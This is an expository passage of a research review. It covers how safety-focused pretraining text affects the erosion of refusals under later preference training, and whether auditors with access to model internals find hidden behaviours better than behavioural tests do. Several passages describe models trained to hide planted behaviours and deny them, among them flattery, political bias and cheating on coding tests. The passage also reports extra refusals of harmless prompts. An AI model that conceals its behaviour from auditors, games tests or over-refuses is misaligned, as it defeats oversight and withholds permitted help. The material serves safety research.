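Lu and colleagues measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest-unsafe). They counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases, such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning, the safety branch refused slightly fewer requests on average (88.2%) than the web branch (89.5%). The two branches also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and on the average of four capability tests.

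The match in capability is weak evidence, because a model at this stage of training can do very little, and two models that are both close to guessing will get similar scores. The safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU and 28.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and guessing gives about 25% on both.

The six branches match only approximately in refusal. None of the other five differed significantly from the safety branch, but with three seeds per branch, only a large difference would have been significant. Three of the five p-values lay between 0.069 and 0.083. A test of all six branches together gave F = 3.3, slightly above the 5% significance threshold of about 3.1. The branches probably differed a little in refusal before instruction tuning, though much less than they did after it.

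### What preference optimization removes

The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the model minimizes

−log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since fine-tuning, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its fine-tuned version. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The 60,000 pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that favours helpful responses. This training does not aim to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and all the branches refused less often after it.

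Lu and colleagues call this drop refusal erosion. If R is the share of requests that a model refuses, then

erosion = R after fine-tuning − R after DPO

protection = erosion of the web branch − erosion of the branch in question

| Test | Web branch: points lost | Safety branch: points lost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
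| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

On average, the refusal rate fell 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, so the protection is 8.2 points. The web branch ended at about 57.3% refusal and the safety branch at about 64.2%. This final gap of 6.9 points is the more cautious estimate of the effect, because the safety branch started slightly lower and so had slightly less to lose.

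About two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest-unsafe, which has only 200 requests, but the other two tests also show protection. Nearly a fifth of the 1,000 BeaverTails requests also appeared in the text used to build the safety corpus, so they are excluded from the table.

Phrase matching is a crude way to detect refusals, so the team checked it against a classifier, WildGuard. WildGuard made many errors on jailbreaks in the study of 25 corpora, but here the two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of responses. Averaged over five sets of prompts, the protection was 9.3 points by phrase matching and 8.2 by WildGuard.

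### Which text protects refusal, and when

The DCLM and maths branches gained no protection. The normative branch gained almost none on average, although its text contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. Exposure to more refusal phrases is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the safety branch kept its refusals.

The synthetic branch gained a lot of protection on XSTest-unsafe, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, its overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Safety text had the most consistent effect, but machine-written lessons apparently helped too, and the study doesn't establish why.

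In one further control, a branch that went straight from the checkpoint to fine-tuning lost 37.8 points, so training on ordinary web text in the window reduced the loss by 5.6 points. In another, a single pass through the 219 million tokens of safety text gave most of the safety branch's protection, so repetition does not explain that branch's result.

The most informative control changed only the order of the text. Two more branches each trained on 500 million tokens of DCLM web text and 500 million tokens of safety text. The branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests, or 20.9 on average. The branch trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, or 35.9 on average. Training on 500 million tokens of web text was therefore enough to remove the benefit of the earlier safety text.

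### Other updates and a second model

The effect also appears with reinforcement learning, not only with DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the fine-tuned web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. GRPO rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving far from its fine-tuned version. Both branches went from almost no correct answers to similar accuracy, 59.4% for the web branch and 58.7% for the safety branch. But the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, while the safety branch's fell by only 6.1.

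A second arithmetic task, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, gave a similar result. Accuracy reached about 40% in both branches, but refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The safety branch can therefore keep more of its refusal without learning less of the new task.

DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' responses, had a smaller effect. The web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety branch 6.8. This dataset has only about 20,000 usable comparisons, and training on it took about a third as many steps.

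The team also repeated the web and safety windows on Pythia-1B, starting from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens. The web branch fell 25.3 points, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and the safety branch fell 10.5 points, from 79.6% to 69.1%, so the protection was 14.8 points. The safety branch's lower start can't explain the whole effect, because that branch finished 10.1 points above the web branch. But the starting scores were less closely matched here, differing by nearly five points before DPO, so this is a weaker case of matched behaviour.

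### One training run per window

The three seeds in this study repeat the fine-tuning, the later training and the evaluation, but each branch went through the 500-million-token window only once. The repeats do capture noise from fine-tuning, which can be large. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned chat models on harmless data with three seeds each. The share of harmful requests that a model answered differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In the main DPO experiment, by contrast, the protection had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across seeds.

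We don't know how much the result would change if this window were rerun with a new seed. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to a small model's weights partway through pretraining, then continued training the altered and original versions on identical text. From one sensitive checkpoint, the two versions disagreed on 35.7% of next-token predictions and 16.2% of benchmark answers after 200 steps, though their losses were nearly equal. The two versions of OLMo-2-1B disagreed on only about 2.3% of next-token predictions after 1,000 steps. But a new seed would also change the order of the text, which is a larger disturbance than a tiny change to the weights.

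In the study of 25 corpora, refusal varied somewhat more between pretraining runs than between post-training seeds. But branches from one checkpoint should differ less than complete pretraining runs do.

The single-pass branch, the branch with safety text last and the Pythia branch provide some indirect replication. Each went through a separately trained window, and all three lost less refusal than the branches they were compared with. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, but 8.2 points is an uncertain estimate of its size. One run per window is too few to judge smaller differences, such as the mixed results of the normative branch.

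### A smaller effect later in training

The effect shrank when Lu and colleagues started from later checkpoints and kept the window at 500 million tokens:

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of prior training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

These figures include the BeaverTails requests that overlap with the safety corpus. Excluding them lowers the first figure from 9.1 to 8.2. The middle estimate has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could be zero.

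Shrinking the window also weakened the protection. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. The window's share of all training therefore seems to matter, though it may not be the only reason for the decline. At 4 trillion tokens, both branches still refused more than 99% of AdvBench requests after DPO, so there was almost no loss of refusals to prevent on that test.

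A window would need about 40 billion tokens to make up 1% of prior training at that point. That is realistic, since Olmo 3's midtraining stage has 100 billion. But the study did not test whether a window that large would restore the effect.

### What the extra refusals are worth

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests. In the check against WildGuard, it kept 13.5 points more of its refusal than the web branch did on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains acceptable prompts that look harmful. The difference was similar, at 13.2 points, on the harmful requests in XSTest-unsafe. The safety window therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm. In Pythia, the two branches refused harmless prompts at nearly the same rate (37.8% and 37.7%).

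After DPO, the safety branch averaged 40.2% on the four capability tests, compared with 41.1% for the web branch. Most of this gap existed before DPO. WildGuard's ratings of how harmful the responses were differed at most weakly between the branches, so it is unclear whether the additional refusals made the model safer. The difference in refusals also depends on how strong the later training is. With a lower DPO learning rate, refusal rates fell less in both branches and ended at similar levels.

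### What could differ inside the branches

The branches responded differently to the same update, so their weights must have differed. This was already almost certain because they had trained on different text. The result doesn't identify a circuit or show that the branches refuse by different mechanisms.

The models might differ only in how strongly they favour refusal. Lu and colleagues generated responses by always taking the most probable next token, which hides such differences. Suppose the only options are refusing and complying, and one model gives refusal a probability of 90% and another 60%. Both refuse, but if later training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 in each model, the probabilities fall to 77% and 36%, and only the first model still refuses. Comparing refusal probabilities before DPO could reveal such a difference without studying the models' internals.

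The study's internal measurements cover only one seed of the web and safety branches. DPO changed the weights by about 0.17% of their size in both. Activations moved by similar amounts, slightly more in the safety branch on borderline prompts (2.24 compared with 2.01, in hundredths), so a smaller change from DPO does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The team also measured activations along a refusal direction, but this did not cleanly separate the two branches. They didn't ablate the direction or patch activations between branches, so the reason the refusals survived remains unknown.

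Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied the same probes to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original models, including in one version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared at the last token before the model's answer. There, the distance between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, fell to a median of 38% of its original value in versions whose refusal had weakened, but only to 87% in the others. Fine-tuning apparently preserves the information that a request is harmful and changes something closer to the choice of response. This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not intervene on the activations.

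They also found that the original model's probe score was a poor guide to which harmful requests the fine-tuned model would answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply removes the original model's weakest refusals first. However, a probe score is not a refusal probability, and these models went through supervised fine-tuning, not DPO or reinforcement learning. Applying the same method to the web and safety branches would show whether the safety window reduces the change at the last token before the answer.

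### Seeing the later training data early

In a related experiment, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a hidden difference in how well models remember a subject (*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*). They pretrained models with 135 million weights on web text mixed with varying amounts of text about music. They then trained every model on the music text until its loss stopped improving, and finally on chemistry text.

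After the music stage, the models had nearly the same loss on music, regardless of how much they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models between the two stages would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, so the team ran a second version in which each model saw every music document exactly once. Moving more of the music text into pretraining raised the loss on music before the chemistry stage but lowered it afterwards. So the timing of the text matters as well as the amount, although the models in this version did not start the chemistry stage with the same loss on music.

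At a billion weights, early exposure again helped when the second stage used music or a modern mixture of instructions. When the second stage used FLAN, an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve the balance between remembering the instructions and learning the next subject.

Feng and colleagues propose a mechanism, which they analyse in a two-layer linear network. Such a network learns a set of separate features, each with a strength s. Leaving out a regularization term, one training step changes a feature's strength from s to

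s − 2ηs(s² − t²)

where t is the strength that the task calls for and η is the learning rate. If s is 0, the step leaves it at 0. The explanation then has three steps:

1. Some features are useful only for the post-training subject. General text does not activate them, so ordinary pretraining leaves them at zero. Mixing in enough of the subject's text gives them a positive strength.
2. Post-training can strengthen only the features that already exist. A model without early exposure has to alter features that it also uses for other tasks, while a model with early exposure can use the specialized ones.
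3. The final stage overwrites the shared features but does not activate the specialized ones, so only the model with early exposure keeps what it learned.

If language models work this way, two models could perform a task about equally well using different features, and only one would keep the ability after further training. Nobody has yet found these specialized features in the trained language models. A check on OLMo 2 7B fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on chemistry, it forgot unfamiliar instruction examples about four times as much as ones that had been familiar after pretraining, even when its loss on both had been equal before the fine-tuning.

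This account explains less well why the order of the safety text matters. In the linear network, unrelated text leaves a specialized feature intact, so safety text should protect refusal even when web pages follow it. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the web pages removed the protection. They may have altered the same features the safety text had changed, since general web text also contains threats, advice and discussions of harm.

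In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) also seem to reach the opposite conclusion about timing. They mixed 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of a model with a billion weights, repeating the text as needed over 200 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on the same subject, these models had 0.8% to 2.0% lower loss on it than models trained on it only during fine-tuning, and they retained more general knowledge. The researchers advise developers to add such text "as early in training as possible".

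The two findings are compatible because the models in this experiment saw the specialized text both early in pretraining and at the end. They also had a lower loss on the subject before fine-tuning, so an ordinary test would have shown the difference. Starting early did not always help. With only 30 million tokens of music text, adding the text in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than repeating it from the beginning, which led to overfitting.

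The same limit applies to Sam and colleagues' experiment on when to introduce safety material, because every model that received the material kept seeing it until the end of pretraining. Testing whether early safety text has a lasting effect of its own requires stopping it and continuing with other text, as in the safety-first branch.

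## Whether examining internals finds what behavioural tests miss

After fine-tuning, the web and safety branches refused harmful requests about equally often. A difference appeared only after further training, when one lost more of its refusals than the other. To find such differences, some researchers want evaluators to have access to a model's weights, activations and training records, while others want a wider range of behavioural tests. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare auditors who have internal readings with auditors who don't. The readings helped a lot in some experiments and not at all in others, depending largely on how the tested models were trained.

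### The case for access and the case for wider tests

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read the outputs. With access to the weights, activations and gradients, they can run stronger attacks on the model, fine-tune it and study its computation. With records such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results, they can design tests to suit the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the reason most relevant to models with the same benchmark scores. One model may rely on features that work in new situations and another on a brittle shortcut, and an evaluator who doesn't look inside may not learn which is which until one fails in use. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) applies a similar argument to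 regulation.

By contrast, *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) accepts mechanistic work as a complement to behavioural tests but argues that mechanistic findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because black-box results reflect how the system behaves. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further, arguing that years of mechanistic research have failed to give insight into AI behaviour.

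In its strongest form, this second view is that any hidden difference that matters will show in some behaviour. That is nearly true by definition, since a difference that never affects an output, even after more training or under steering, has no consequences. But it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know which test to run. Fine-tuning a model or steering its activations also normally requires the weights, so an evaluator who relies on those tests already needs much of the access that Casper and colleagues ask for. The remaining dispute is whether an evaluator learns more by reading the internals than by spending the same effort on further tests.

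Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, proved a limit on how much it can tell. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's yes-or-no answer to a new question. The auditor already has some of the model's earlier answers and perhaps its own explanation of them. Adding an internal reading can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(I/2)

where I is the information, in natural units, that the reading gives about the new answer beyond what the auditor already knows. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the earlier answers are enough to predict every new one, I is zero and the reading adds nothing. Internal readings should therefore help most when the auditor can run few tests or doesn't know what to ask.

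### Comparing two models by their answers

An evaluator who doesn't know what changed between two models can start by comparing their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, then used automated methods to describe recurring differences. Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite revealed undocumented changes. For example, the stable version used tables in 0.7% of its answers and the preview version in 13.9%.

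The approach failed on a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. It correctly detected that the model's answers were shorter and sometimes broken, but it missed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that the model never stated it in its answers. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this. Prompts chosen to elicit assumptions about the user might also have worked.

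### Reading the difference in activations

The best evidence that internal access helps comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They tried to work out what a model had been fine-tuned for by comparing it with the original:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
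2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and average the result over all the passages.
3. Translate each average difference into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model then considers most likely.
4. Steer the fine-tuned model along the difference while it answers 20 ordinary requests.

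One of the models acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, it produced a joke about a barista and a physicist that included a "cozy cat coffee".

The team gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent, which could also send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents had no internal readings but saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests and could send up to 50 prompts. A grading model scored each description from 1 to 5, where a score of 2 or more meant the agent had found the broad objective.

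| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With internal readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With internal readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without internal readings | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others had trained on harmful advice, a word-guessing game or the number sequences. Prompting worked well on the guessing-game models, because their outputs reveal the game, so the advantage of internal readings comes mainly from the other models.

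The readings are so clear because the fine-tuning texts all share a subject. A constant shift towards that subject lowers the model's error on all of them. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the original model's values. Error rose on the fine-tuning text in all three models tested and fell on ordinary web text in two of them, which suggests the shift is a form of overfitting.

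More varied training text mostly removes the traces. Adding one passage of ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data for every ten synthetic documents made them much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. This may be partly because the models learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no trace.

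This makes the method a poor fit for comparing most pretraining corpora, which are far more varied than a set of documents about cake baking. The method also requires both models to use the same coordinates. Separate pretraining runs produce models with different coordinates, so Chang and colleagues had to rotate refusal directions to carry them from one run to another. The method would work better on branches from one checkpoint, such as the web and safety branches, particularly because each ended its pretraining on one kind of text.

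### Auditors with and without internal tools

Larger auditing experiments have found smaller benefits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

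With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the chat format. This requires more control over the prompt than a chat window allows, but no readings of the model's internals.

The internal tools included steering and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, each labelled with the kind of text that triggers it. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

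Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them and found the bias 8 times. But it found the bias 15 times with a tool that made the model continue a given opening. For a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no tool for examining internals helped, while having the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed the behaviour in nearly every investigation.

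Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features for competitive programming, but the agent mostly asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An agent can therefore fail with a tool even when the internals contain useful information.

In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues tested more directly whether examining a model's internals provides information that its answers don't. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a false rule. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one other source of information, and had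 to predict its other decisions.

| Further information | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching works backwards from the answer to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it. It was the best internal method, and it beat the model's own explanation except when that explanation was correct. When the auditor saw only three decisions, relevance patching added about 10 points where the explanation was missing or false, and this advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. This is what one would expect if internal readings partly substitute for further tests.

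A simpler method, which uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact, added about 3 points whatever kind of explanation the model gave. The remaining internal methods, including the logit lens, added almost nothing. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of a model into the words they most suggest. For the car-buying models, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the fact belonged to the hidden rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, these figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed what the model was reading about, which is much less useful to an auditor than what the model based its decision on.

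### How the test models affect the result

These negative results may partly reflect damage to the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that 80 of the *Pando* models scored 86% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. They retrained these models with the same hidden rules but used preference optimization, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most.

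Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from another project. The logit lens tended to reveal a model's planted behaviour more successfully when the model scored higher on MMLU (a rank correlation of 0.76). Two of the models each showed the same false beliefs about cake baking about 71% of the time, but the logit lens surfaced baking-related words more often in the one that chatted normally than in the one that repeated itself. Matching models on one behaviour therefore did not make their internals equally easy to read, although an ordinary conversation would have told these two apart.

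Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, so a planted behaviour can make an internal method look better than it would on differences that come from pretraining, though it can also make the method look worse. None of these auditing experiments tests models pretrained on different corpora, so they are only indirect evidence about how well internal tools would work on such models.

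### Circuits that depend on the method

Comparing mechanisms is harder than guessing a hidden behaviour, because the evaluator has to know that a difference comes from the models and not from the method. With the number embeddings, for example, one measurement hardly changed when the training text did, while another fell to chance level. Comparing circuits raises a similar problem.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five models. They used two automated methods, relevance patching and edge attribution patching, which quickly estimate the effect of activation patching on every component. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, then defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples.

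The overlap between two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 components that share 10 would have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23. Edge attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

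Ablation confirmed that these circuits are not specific to their tasks. When components were selected with edge attribution patching, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits did contain important components, since removing them usually did more harm than removing random ones. But most tasks apparently depend on many of the same general-purpose components. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were the large blocks that process each token between attention steps.

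Breaking these blocks into individual neurons made the circuits task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its score by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. However, the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, while recurring whole components made up 78% to 89%. Neither neurons nor whole components gave a description that was both stable across examples and specific to the task.

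Low overlap between the circuits of two models trained on different corpora could come from finding them with different methods, and high overlap could come from components that nearly every task uses. A fair comparison would therefore use one method throughout and include circuits for other tasks as a baseline, along with repeated runs on the same corpus.

### Why a single component can mislead

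Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that some of this difficulty is unavoidable when a researcher inspects one part of a model at a time. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". To choose the next closing bracket, a model has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The obvious way is for an attention head to attend directly to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so.

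The proof concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Take a string and insert β copies of some matched pair, such as "()". These don't change which bracket is unmatched, so the right prediction stays the same. If v is what the rest of the string adds to the second layer's attention output and s is what each pair adds, the normalized output is

(v + βs) / ‖v + βs‖

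As β grows, this approaches s/‖s‖, which contains no information about v and so none about the unmatched bracket. A model that works at every length must therefore have s = 0, meaning the two brackets of a matched pair cancel. After "[()", for example, the round brackets cancel and only the "[" remains.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Wen and colleagues showed that even a head that attends equally to every earlier token can solve the task perfectly. Its attention map would be flat and contain no information about brackets.

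A second result concerns individual weight matrices. For any one matrix in a large enough transformer with random weights, there are, with high probability, two ways to set some of the network's weights to zero so that the resulting networks closely approximate two different smaller transformers. The chosen matrix is identical in both resulting networks, so inspecting it alone could not tell them apart.

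These proofs show that misleading cases exist, but such cases also appeared in ordinary training. Small models trained from different random seeds all scored at least 97% but had very different attention patterns. The average squared difference between two models' attention maps was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random values. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to a particular form, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained architecture can make solutions much more alike.

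The same study also offers evidence for examining internals. Wen and colleagues measured how far matched brackets failed to cancel, which depends on how several parts of the model work together. Models with better cancellation were more accurate on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. An internal measurement can therefore predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs when researchers have a theory of what to measure. In this case, though, testing the models on longer strings would have given the same answer.

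### What evaluators and developers do now

Outside evaluators still publish mostly behavioural evidence. According to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 leading models in 2024 and 2025, in some cases with more than black-box access. Its reports describe how the models behaved under test and usually don't include internal probes that others could reproduce. The same is true of reports from Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which also test models for safety. The paper proposes that evaluators also show a reproducible internal correlate of a capability or its absence.

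Such a correlate would be weak evidence unless an intervention showed that the model uses it. Showing that a mechanism is absent is harder still. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that a researcher who finds no sign of a mechanism may have missed it. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since a model that has passed every test so far might fail the next one.

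Some developers have become more selective about internal methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges methods by how well they do on practical safety tasks. He cited work at Anthropic in which simple steering of a Claude Sonnet model worked better than more complex methods.

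Training records can make findings about a model's internals easier to check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a growing practice in which researchers examine a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training corpus to test it. Outside researchers can do this for a model with a public corpus and recipe, such as Olmo 3. For other models, they need the developer to share the data or run the search.
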